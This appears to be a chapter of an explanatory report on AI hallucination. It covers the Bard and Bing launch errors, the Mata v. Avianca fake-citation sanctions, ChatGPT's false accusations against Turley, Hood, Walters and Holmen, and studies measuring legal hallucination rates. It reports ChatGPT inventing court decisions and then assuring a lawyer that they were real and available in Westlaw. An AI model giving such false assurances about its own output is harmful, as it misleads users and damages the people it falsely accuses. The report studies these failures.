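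Other parts of the demonstration were harder to judge, and the number of errors found depended on how many claims reviewers checked. Bing told shoppers that a Bissell pet vacuum was noisy and had a short, 16-foot cord, but the article it cited was about a cordless model and contained neither complaint. Brereton first said Bing had made this up, then added a note that a corded vacuum with the same name exists, so Bing had presumably confused the two. He approved of only one entry in Bing's list of Mexico City nightlife, a venue called Guadalajara de Noche. Zhao and colleagues found an error in that entry too, because Bing had the venue opening at 8 pm and it opened at 5:30 pm according to their source.

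Zhao and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba also went through Microsoft's published examples. One answer about top Japanese poets included Gackt, a rock singer. Across 12 examples, they found at least 21 cases of content with no basis in the sources Bing had cited. A few of their complaints are about omissions rather than hallucinations, such as a list of craft materials that left out the scissors.

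Microsoft replied that it was aware of Brereton's report, had analysed its findings, and expected mistakes during the preview period. It already had a disclaimer advising users to check the facts, which its presenter had not done. The disclaimer is much the same defence as Meta's warning on Galactica.

Bing's errors drew far less attention than Bard's, although they were more numerous and easier to verify. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists 14 reports for the Bard advertisement and one, Brereton's post, for the Bing demonstration. Those counts overstate the difference, because the list omits Fortune and CNBC articles that covered the Bing errors. Bard's error probably drew more attention because astronomers who saw Google's advertisement already knew the correct answer, while hardly anyone knows Gap's operating margin.

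Newsrooms were finding similar problems in articles they had already published. The news site CNET had used an AI tool to write stories, some of which contained factual errors or plagiarism, according to Coulter and Bensinger. CNET had to issue corrections, which record only the errors that someone has found.

### What errors in a demonstration reveal about the error rate

If a chatbot gets each claim wrong 5% of the time and its errors are independent, a demonstration with ten claims has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of containing at least one error. The chance would be about 10% with an error rate of 1%, and 89% with an error rate of 20%. One error in a launch demonstration would therefore not be surprising from either a fairly accurate system or a poor one.

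Bard's advertisement gave even less information about the model's error rate. If each of its three bullet points counts as one claim, one of the three was wrong, and the standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 1% to 91%.

The Bing table is better evidence. If Bing had got each figure wrong only 5% of the time, the chance of seven or more errors in twelve would be about one in two million. That calculation assumes the errors were independent, and they were not. If Bing used the wrong document for one company, it could have got several figures wrong at once, so the seven errors are closer to one or two bad readings than to seven separate mistakes. The same dependence lowers the 40% in the earlier example, because clustered errors leave more demonstrations with none. Even so, the table is good reason to doubt that Bing could reliably copy figures from a financial report,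 and it received a fraction of the coverage.

Google and Microsoft did not pick their examples at random. Marketing staff presumably choose answers that look good, which should make a demonstration more accurate than everyday use. Journalists, like the people who posted about Galactica, mostly report the wrong answers. Measuring an error rate requires choosing questions without knowing how the system will answer them and counting the correct claims as well as the false ones, as later audits of AI search engines did. Zhao and colleagues counted 21 unsupported statements in Bing's examples but did not count the supported ones, so their count does not give an error rate.

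## Court cases and accusations invented by ChatGPT, 2023

The mistakes in the Bard and Bing launches mainly embarrassed Google and Microsoft. In the same months, ChatGPT invented court decisions and crimes that harmed other people: lawyers who relied on the decisions, and a professor, a mayor and a radio host whom it falsely accused of wrongdoing. The lawyers' case is also better documented than a product launch, because a judge questioned them under oath and published his reasons.

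### How six nonexistent decisions reached a federal court

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his left knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Avianca moved the case from state to federal court, where Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not admitted to practise. Schwartz kept doing the work, and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed it.

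In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had sued after the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, the treaty that covers injuries on international flights. Schwartz wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused, or "tolled", this limit. His firm worked mostly in state courts, and its research subscription gave him little access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

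Schwartz's first prompt told ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the deadline. It replied with general explanations and no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT described decisions that no court had made. These later prompts implied that there was something to find, as did AI Weirdness's request to Galactica for a fusion citation, though Schwartz, unlike AI Weirdness, believed that there was.

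LoDuca signed the resulting brief under penalty of perjury and filed it on 1 March. He had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases. On 15 March Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of them, and named seven. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it and later explained to the court why it had not alarmed him: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get."

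The judge also searched without success, and on 11 and 12 April he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine of the decisions. LoDuca asked for another week, falsely saying that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was going away. On 25 April he filed copies or extracts of eight, which Schwartz had assembled. ChatGPT had written six of the eight. In the covering affidavit, LoDuca attributed the gaps to an unnamed "online database" and said that the ninth decision, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, could not be found.

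On 4 May the judge ordered LoDuca to show why he should not face sanctions. Schwartz admitted on 25 May that ChatGPT had produced the cases, and attached screenshots from his phone. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real and whether the others were fake. It answered that they were all real and that he could find them in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases of American law.

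Castel could not establish when that exchange took place. Schwartz's affidavit of 25 May gave it as a reason he had trusted the cases, which suggests that he asked before at least one of the filings. In a second declaration, on 6 June, he wrote that he had asked only after the order of 4 May, when he already suspected the answer would be false. The familiar story, in which ChatGPT reassured a worried lawyer before he filed the brief, relies on the first account, which Schwartz abandoned. Whatever the date, the screenshots show that ChatGPT told him a case it had made up was real.

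At the hearing on 8 June, Schwartz conceded that he had done hardly any research outside ChatGPT, although he had sworn that he used it to supplement his research. He also testified that he had looked for the full *Varghese* decision and could not find it. On 22 June the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. In a separate ruling, he dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late.

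### Real judges, real page numbers and an invented case

American lawyers cite a decision by its place in a printed series. *Varghese* carried the citation 925 F.3d 1339, which means page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the *Federal Reporter*. Anyone with access to the series can see what is on that page. Castel looked, and went on to check the names, the docket number and the cases that the fake opinion itself cited:

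| Part of the opinion | What was real | What was false |
|---|---|---|
| The three judges | All were federal appeals judges | One of them sat on a different court, and none had decided such a case |
| Docket number 18-13694 | The court had used this number | It belonged to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* |
| 925 F.3d 1339 | The volume and page exist | They fall within another court's decision, *J.D. v. Azar* |
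| *Holliday v. Atlantic Capital*, cited as precedent | The volume and page exist | The case does not, and *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* is at that place |
| *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, cited as precedent | The Supreme Court decided a case of this name in 1996 | The court, date and citation, and any connection with bankruptcy |
| *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, cited as precedent | The name and the citation | The words quoted from it |

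The judge listed twelve precedents cited in *Varghese*. Six did not exist as cited, and the other six were real decisions that did not contain the quoted words or did not support the point. He called the legal analysis "gibberish". The invented opinion begins with a widow suing over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a suit by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had refused to let board in Bangkok. He files for one kind of bankruptcy and later, without explanation, is in another. The text ends without a conclusion.

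Two other fake cases have the same mixture of real and false details. *Miller v. United Airlines* concerns a real 1991 crash but dates the airline's bankruptcy to 1992, although United appears not to have filed until 2002. *Petersen v. Iran Air* confuses the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cites itself as precedent.

*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who collects such cases, as explaining that legal citations always have the same format, so a model can easily follow the template. Galactica's references had mixed real and false parts in the same way.

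The mixture also affects how hard the errors are to count. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, sort false legal citations into five kinds: cases that do not exist, names that do not match the citation, wrong page references, altered quotations, and real cases that do not support the stated point. A program can catch a missing case or a mismatched name with a database lookup, but someone has to read the decision to catch the rest. *Varghese* contains at least four of the five kinds, so a checker who only asked whether each cited case existed would have passed half of the precedents on the judge's list. The same check would have missed errors in Schwartz's brief. According to a footnote in the sanctions order, only one of the genuine authorities the brief cited fully supported its point, and one other partly did.

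### The model's error and the lawyers' bad faith

Castel opened his order by remarking that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool. He punished the lawyers under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, anyone who signs a filing vouches, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. If the other side asks for a Rule 11 penalty, the judge only has to find that the lawyer was objectively unreasonable. Because Castel had raised the matter himself, he had to find subjective bad faith, meaning that the lawyers knew a statement was false or deliberately avoided finding out.

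Castel wrote that "poor and sloppy research" would merely have been unreasonable, so the lawyers' trust in ChatGPT did not in itself meet that standard. He found that LoDuca acted in bad faith by swearing to papers he had not tried to check and by giving a false excuse about a vacation. His finding against Schwartz relied on Schwartz's silence after the failed search for *Varghese*, his claim that ChatGPT had only supplemented his research, and his changing account of the screenshots. Castel added that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had told the truth soon after Avianca's reply or the April orders.

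The $5,000 penalty is therefore a poor measure of how badly ChatGPT performed. One invented case and the same two months of evasion might have cost as much, while a lawyer who withdrew thirty invented cases the next morning might have paid nothing. OpenAI was not a party, and nobody gave evidence about ChatGPT's error rate. The only evidence of its behavior in the record is one user's conversation about one narrow question, in which it made up at least six decisions and later said they were real. That conversation shows that an invention could survive several requests for detail, but not how many other lawyers asked about real law that spring and got real cases.

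Some lawyers have continued to use chatbots to check chatbot output. In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana, Jerry Edwards, fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. According to The Straits Times, a clerk had spotted fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that did not appear in the original rulings or misrepresented them.

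### Three people accused of things they had not done

Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, was researching ChatGPT when he asked it for five examples of sexual harassment by American law professors, with quotations from newspaper articles. One of the examples named Jonathan Turley, who teaches law at George Washington University. The College Fix's *ChatGPT makes up stories to accuse professors of sexual misconduct* reproduces the entry, which placed Turley at Georgetown University, described a former student's accusation of sexual comments and attempted touching on a class trip to Alaska, and cited The Washington Post of 21 March 2018.

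According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT falsely accuses law prof of sexual harassment; is libel suit possible?*, Turley has never taken students on a trip to Alaska or anywhere else, nobody has accused him of harassing a student, and the Post article does not exist. As in *Varghese*, the invented material included the names of a real person and a real publication. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Falsely Accused Me Of Sexually Harassing A Student* reports that Turley later told Fox News that three of the five stories were clearly false. Few of these episodes provide an error count out of a known total, but this one comes from a single prompt that demanded exactly five accusations, so it is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT errs on ordinary questions.

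Volokh's request invited accusations, but ChatGPT seems to have produced false ones about Brian Hood without such prompting. Hood was elected mayor of Hepburn Shire, northwest of Melbourne, in November 2022, and members of the public told him about the false claims in ChatGPT's output, according to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023). The output named him as a guilty party in a bribery scandal of the early 2000s involving subsidiaries of Australia's central bank, and stated that he had gone to prison. Hood was in fact the whistleblower. Crikey reports that his lawyers sent OpenAI a concerns notice, a formal step before an Australian defamation suit, on 21 March 2023.

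The accusation against Hood, unlike the one against Turley, involved a real scandal in which he had played a part, but ChatGPT got his role wrong. A reader who looked up the scandal would find Hood's name and might take that as confirmation, which makes the claim more dangerous than one whose source cannot be found.

Many people hoped for a test case, but Hood dropped the matter. He told The Courier that a defamation case in the Supreme Court was too expensive for an average person (*Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*). The lack of a judgment in his favour is therefore a result of legal costs and doesn't show whether his complaint was sound.

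Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate in the US state of Georgia, sued OpenAI in June 2023. A journalist, Fred Riehl, had given ChatGPT a link to a complaint that a gun-rights group had filed against the attorney general of Washington state and asked for a summary. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links. When Riehl tried again, it summarized an invented lawsuit in which the group accused Walters of embezzling its money. Summaries are normally tested for faithfulness to a source document, but here the model had no document, so it answered from its training, as it would any open question.

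In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of a county court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, the chatbot had just replied that it could not read the link, and Riehl had the real complaint. Riehl found out within about an hour and a half that the summary was false, and he never published it. The judge also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. She noted the company's efforts to reduce such errors and its warnings about them, and Walters had offered no standard of care that it had failed to meet. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual harm.

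The ruling favours OpenAI, but it rests on narrow facts. A neighbour who asks about Hood and believes the answer is in a different position from a journalist who has the true document. The judge also did not need to know how often ChatGPT invents crimes. Walters might have had an argument about fault if he could have shown that OpenAI's model invented them far more often than a comparable one, but in 2023 there was no accepted measure of this.

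404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* later found that ChatGPT broke down when a user asked about Turley by name. If OpenAI blocked the name on purpose, the fix resembled Galactica's subject filter. It would block every true statement about him along with the false accusation, without reducing ChatGPT's tendency to invent accusations.

### What judges and regulators asked for

The official responses were duties on the people who used the output, requests to OpenAI for records, and efforts to correct statements about particular people. None of them required anyone to measure how often a chatbot's statements are false.

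Within a week of Schwartz's admission, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring a certificate from every lawyer appearing before him. The lawyer had to state either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing, or that a human had checked the AI's language against printed reporters or a traditional legal database. Michael Baylson, a federal judge in Philadelphia, soon ordered lawyers to disclose any use of AI and certify that they had verified each citation.

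Other judges thought such orders unnecessary because Rule 11 already made lawyers responsible for every citation. The federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a certification rule in late 2023 and dropped it the following year. The duty to verify citations has still spread in other forms. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

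Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite standing orders, ethics opinions and training courses. The orders may still have helped, but nobody knows how many false citations lawyers caught while complying with them. A certificate records only that the final version is free of false citations. The orders of Starr and Baylson did not ask lawyers how many of the chatbot's citations they had thrown out. If courts had asked, the certificates would have provided a large, if untidy, survey of error rates.

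In July 2023 The Washington Post published a 20-page demand that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, had sent to OpenAI. The agency asked for details of complaints that the company's products had made false, misleading or disparaging statements about people, and of the steps OpenAI had taken to address them. It also asked for any research, testing or surveys on how well consumers understood the accuracy and reliability of the output. Of these bodies, the FTC came closest to the question of measurement, but its demand only required OpenAI to hand over material it already had, and surveys of consumers' beliefs about accuracy don't test how accurate the output is.

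Unlike American law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires that personal data be accurate, and that whoever processes them take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. At the end of March 2023, before most of the accusations against named people had reached the press, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. One of its several grounds was that ChatGPT's output about people did not always match the facts. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy and restored it about a month later, after agreeing to conditions that included a way for people to have false statements about themselves corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible.

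ChatGPT's false statements about people proved hard to correct. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it could not correct the date. Kalai and colleagues later used birthdays as an example to explain why models guess. In March 2025 noyb complained on behalf of a Norwegian, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the convicted murderer of two of his children. The story correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The group asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and to fine the company.

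A joint task force of European regulators reported in May 2024 that warning users about unreliable output helped with transparency but did not satisfy the duty of accuracy. A year later the judge in Georgia treated OpenAI's warnings as an important reason to rule in its favour. These positions do not contradict each other because the legal tests differ. Defamation depends on what a reader would believe and whether the publisher was careless, and a warning changes what the reader believes. Compliance with the data-protection duty of accuracy depends on whether the statement about the person is right, and a warning does not correct the statement.

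But the European duty applies to one person's data at a time. A regulator can find that ChatGPT was wrong about Holmen without knowing how often it is wrong about other people. The call to measure error rates came from researchers. Liu and colleagues recommend that model developers make monitoring the rate of false legal citations a priority, including in their free products, and that models abstain when they are not good enough for legal work.

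### The count of filings since *Mata*

Charlotin began *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of these cases, in April 2025, when he was teaching lawyers about language models and noticed how little data there was on hallucinations. It includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on false material from an AI system, typically an invented citation. Allegations alone don't usually qualify, though he includes some at his discretion.

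The earliest cases came before the penalty in *Mata*. In April 2023 Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer who had filed a "fable" co-written with ChatGPT. On 8 May an appeal court in Western Australia found that a man representing himself had cited fictitious authorities, and thought an AI program might have helped him.

The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, some 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and 1,600 in June, of which the United States accounted for 1,116. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 on 23 November. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), so the lawyers in *Mata* are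 not typical.

The total is still growing, but the number of new cases per quarter has started to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes this largely to better models and tools, and says there are not that many cases, "all things considered".

The fall may be real, but the recent quarters are probably incomplete. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 entries from before 2026 if the quarters follow the dates of the decisions. The database had only about 712 entries three days before 2026 began, so more than 230 older decisions must have been added later, raising the earlier total by about a third. Late additions on that scale could erase the 14% drop from the second quarter to the third.

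Even a complete list would not give an error rate. Five quantities, multiplied together, determine how many decisions enter the database:

entries = F × a × h × s × d

Here F is the number of court filings, a is the share drafted with AI, and h is the chance that such a draft contains an invented citation. Then s is the chance that the filer leaves the citation in, and d is the chance that somebody notices, a court writes about it and the database picks up the decision. Only h describes the model, and it also depends on what the user asked for.

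Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of a million filings are drafted with AI and that 5% of those drafts contain an invention. If filers leave one in five of these inventions in the final filing, and half of those reach the database, it would have 500 entries. Now suppose that the use of AI doubles, the model's error rate halves, and courts and reporters become more alert, so that 80% reach the database. It would then have 800 entries, 60% more, despite the lower error rate.

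AI use has been rising. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Alertness to invented citations has presumably risen too, because judges who have read about *Mata* know to look up a strange citation, and newspaper coverage of the database prompts readers to send in more cases.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons why entries are missing: many fabrications probably go unnoticed, judges often don't mention the ones they notice, and most American decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings are not in the databases that researchers search. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage of the United States is especially strong because court information is easier to obtain there, so the American share of the total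 partly reflects access to records.

Lists of this kind also differ in what they count as one case. The entry for *Mata* records ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases, but it counts once, the same as a filing with a single bad citation. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had reached 100 entries in October 2026. Lee includes suspected and disputed errors, and warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. He provisionally classifies 64% of the entries as involving people or companies without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers. He adds that these figures do not show which group makes more mistakes, since that would require knowing how many filings each group made.

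Liu and colleagues did measure a rate. They gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models, checked more than 8,000 citations, and concluded that the free models were probably no longer improving. That seems to conflict with Charlotin's explanation for the falling count. But the latest model whose rate they report is GPT-5.1, and newer ones may be better. Lawyers with paid tools may also have improved their habits while people without lawyers kept using the free ones. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models put more citations in each document and draw them from less familiar cases, which take longer to verify. So even if a model invents a smaller share of its citations, a judge may have just as many to check.

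## How often models fail in the ways the public saw

Researchers have measured how often models invent court cases, invent references in academic writing, and give search answers that their links do not support, which cannot be worked out from the count of court filings.

### Questions about 15,000 real court cases

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, randomly sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts: the district courts (where most cases start), the courts of appeals, and the Supreme Court. They asked four models from 2023 more than 800,000 questions about these cases. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. They answered from what they had learned in training, without retrieval.

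For nine of the 14 kinds of question, the researchers could check the answers against legal databases. Over these nine, GPT-4 gave a false answer 58% of the time and Llama 2 did so 88% of the time. (A later paper by the same team gives the upper figure as 82%.) GPT-4's rate varied enormously with the question and the court. These are some of its rates when the prompt began with a few worked examples:

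| Question about a real case | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 18.1% | 12.9% | 4.8% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49.1% | 83.1% |
| What is its citation? | 68.9% | 46.8% | 27.0% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 79.9% | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| Quote a passage from it | 85.4% | 63.7% | 74.3% |
| Name a case that it cites | 82.8% | 95.8% | 92.8% |

The perfect score in the second row shows very little knowledge. The question included the case's citation, and one series of volumes prints only Supreme Court decisions, so a citation to that series identified the court. For the other two levels, GPT-4 had to choose among 13 appeals courts or 94 district courts.

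Pooled over all the checkable questions and models, the hallucination rate was lowest for the Supreme Court and highest for the district courts. Among Supreme Court cases, it dropped sharply for the 10% that other decisions rely on most. Galactica likewise invented references far more often for papers that its training text rarely mentioned. People without lawyers mostly appear in the lower courts, where the models hallucinated most.

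No database lists the correct answers to questions such as what a case's central holding was, so Dahl and colleagues asked each question twice, with some randomness in the model's choice of words. They then had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one was false. GPT-4 contradicted itself about the holding in 60% of Supreme Court cases, 83% of appeals cases and 77% of district cases, with 100 cases tested at each level. These are minimum error rates, because the test misses a mistake that the model makes both times. GPT-4 was judging its own answers, but on a sample that two of the researchers also judged, it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

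### What refusals do to the rate

According to the table, GPT-4 made fewer mistakes about citations for more obscure courts. This is because it declined to answer more often, which Dahl and colleagues don't count as hallucinating, and not because it knew the district courts' citations better.

The share of correct answers can be worked out from the abstention rates in the paper's appendix. When asked for the citation of a district court case, GPT-4 declined 72.9% of the time and was wrong 27.0% of the time, which leaves about 0.1% for correct answers. GPT-3.5 declined 5.4% of the time and was wrong 94.2% of the time, which leaves 0.4%. Since both models were almost never right, the gap between their error rates reflects how often each one answered instead of declining.

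The wording of a prompt can determine whether a model answers or refuses. GPT-3.5 refused almost every time when asked only for a quotation from a district court opinion, so its hallucination rate was zero. When the prompt first showed three sample quotations from other cases, the model stopped refusing, and almost every quotation it gave was false. The same change raised GPT-4's hallucination rate from 0.1% to 74.3%.

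The researchers concentrated on the results with worked examples because such prompts bring out what a model knows and because experienced users often work that way. They describe abstentions as generally rare, which is true of most of their questions. The main exceptions are citations and quotations, the two things that ChatGPT made up for the lawyers in *Mata*, so a hallucination rate for either means little without the refusal rate.

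### Asking whether an invented case is real

Every case in the main test existed, so a model that always said yes would have scored perfectly on the first question. Dahl and colleagues therefore made up 1,000 cases for each level of court, with plausible parties and a suitable citation, such as "SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong, 656 F.3d 262". They asked the models whether these were real, without giving any examples first:

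| Share of invented cases that the model called real | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.1% | 79.9% | 96.8% |
| PaLM 2 | 17.1% | 67.4% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 3.4% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Schwartz asked ChatGPT a similar question about *Varghese*, an invented appeals court case, when the free version ran on an earlier GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 version tested called 79.9% of the invented appeals cases real, and 99.7% of the genuine ones, so its "yes" was almost useless for checking whether a case existed.

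The researchers thought that GPT-4 and Llama 2 had the opposite bias and simply tended to deny that any case existed. This seems too harsh on GPT-4, which accepted about 76% of the real appeals cases and 3.4% of the invented ones when asked in the same way, so it could tell many of them apart. The invented cases may have been easier to spot than ones written by a model, since SolarFlare Technologies is a much less ordinary name than *Varghese*. The criticism fits Llama 2 better. When the prompt included three examples, the last of them a fake case with the answer "No", it denied the existence of all 15,000 real cases, perhaps because it was copying that last answer.

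GPT-4 did much worse when the question named a real case but contained some other false premise. When asked what a judge had argued in a dissent the judge never wrote, it answered as if the dissent existed 69% of the time for the Supreme Court and 84% for the appeals courts. GPT-3.5 did so 34% and 41% of the time. Llama 2 almost never did, but often because it claimed that the case or the judge did not exist. This kind of question resembles Schwartz's later requests for supporting cases.

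### Legal research tools that look up the law

By 2024 the two companies that dominate American legal research, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, were selling chatbots that retrieved text from the companies' own databases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), the same four researchers and two new colleagues tested three of these products. They wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that nobody could accuse them of keeping only the questions the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Seventy concerned a particular place or a recent change in the law, 30 were about simple facts, and 22 contained a mistaken premise.

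Legal experts graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained any false information or cited a source that did not support what it said. They counted it as incomplete if the tool refused to answer, or if the answer was right but gave no citations for its main points. An independent grader checked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them.

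| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on 17% of questions, but Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete answer to fewer than two questions in five, and nearly half of those answers were wrong. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools, so they were an improvement on a general chatbot.

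The legal research tools also made different mistakes. The errors Magesh and colleagues describe mostly involve real cases. Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*, and described Nebraska's highest court as having reversed the US Supreme Court, which it has no power to do. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real decision by someone else.

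LexisNexis could defend its advertisement by saying that its links led to real documents, but the researchers point out that by this definition, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would be free of hallucinations. A lawyer has to read the cited decision to catch this kind of error, as with the real precedents in *Varghese*. Westlaw's tool sometimes made this difficult by repeating a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspected that the software removed citations to cases Westlaw had flagged as bad law but left their rules in the answer.

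### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a collection of how-to guides, instead of Westlaw's main AI tool. Thomson Reuters complained that this was the wrong product for research into cases and statutes, which is a fair point about the 62% of answers that were incomplete. But LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that the company had turned down three requests for access to the right product. It granted access after the results came out. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that the main tool gave more accurate answers than the how-to tool but hallucinated at nearly twice the rate.

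Thomson Reuters then replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) reports that the company used hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a senior lawyer settling disagreements. This is a sensible design, and customers' questions are better evidence about ordinary use than questions written by academics, but outsiders could not check the tests. Magesh and colleagues noted that legal AI companies published no benchmark results, and a company that chooses its own questions and definition of accuracy has an interest in the outcome.

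The academics' trick questions do not explain the gap between 42% and 90%. The tools did best on the questions with a mistaken premise, partly because graders accepted a refusal on those questions if the tool mentioned that it had found no relevant sources. The tools still hallucinated often on ordinary bar exam questions.

Westlaw hallucinated in 33% of its answers and Lexis+ AI in 17%, partly because Westlaw's answers were longer. They averaged 350 words against 219, and one false statement was enough to fail an answer. If errors were spread evenly over the words, Lexis+ AI would have hallucinated in about 26% of its answers had they been as long as Westlaw's. This rough adjustment would close more than half of the gap, but it may not matter much to a lawyer who has to check all 350 words.

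LexisNexis had less to complain about. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, it advertised that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of the Thomson Reuters product, by which it meant the how-to tool.

### Legal tests since 2025

None of the later legal tests offers a clean before-and-after comparison. The closest is a test of legal research products from October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which put 200 questions about American law to ChatGPT and three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Unlike the Stanford study, it also had a group of lawyers answer the same questions. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the four products scored within four points of each other. Alexi said in a press release that its accuracy was 80%, compared with 71% for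 the lawyers.

The lawyers did not score 100% either, so perfect accuracy was never the realistic alternative. But the test covered none of the products that Magesh and colleagues had examined, and it measured accuracy without giving a separate rate of hallucination. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that all the market leaders were missing. At least one major vendor took part but then did not want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). A benchmark that lets companies withdraw after seeing their scores will tend to make the remaining products look better.

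Results from another test are less encouraging for models that work without retrieval. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had three models write 189 essay answers, and a law graduate checked every statute and precedent they mentioned. Of 441 mentions of precedents, 66.9% were false, compared with 14.8% of 2,575 mentions of statutes. OpenAI's o3, the only model from 2025, did worse than the older GPT-4o. When the prompt contained only the exam question, 34.7% of o3's legal references were false, compared with 11.7% of GPT-4o's.

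o3 and GPT-4o differ even more in their counts of false references than in their rates. Over the same 21 questions, o3 made 681 references, with about 11 false ones per essay, while GPT-4o made 103, with fewer than one false one per essay. The experts still gave o3 higher marks, 29.8 out of 100 against 16.2, so better legal argument evidently did not bring better recall of the law. Giving o3 the relevant statutes and some sample answers cut its rate of false references to 22.8%. These figures concern Japanese law, and a single annotator did the checking, so they cannot be compared directly with the American ones, but they are consistent with the finding by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson that newer models cite more.

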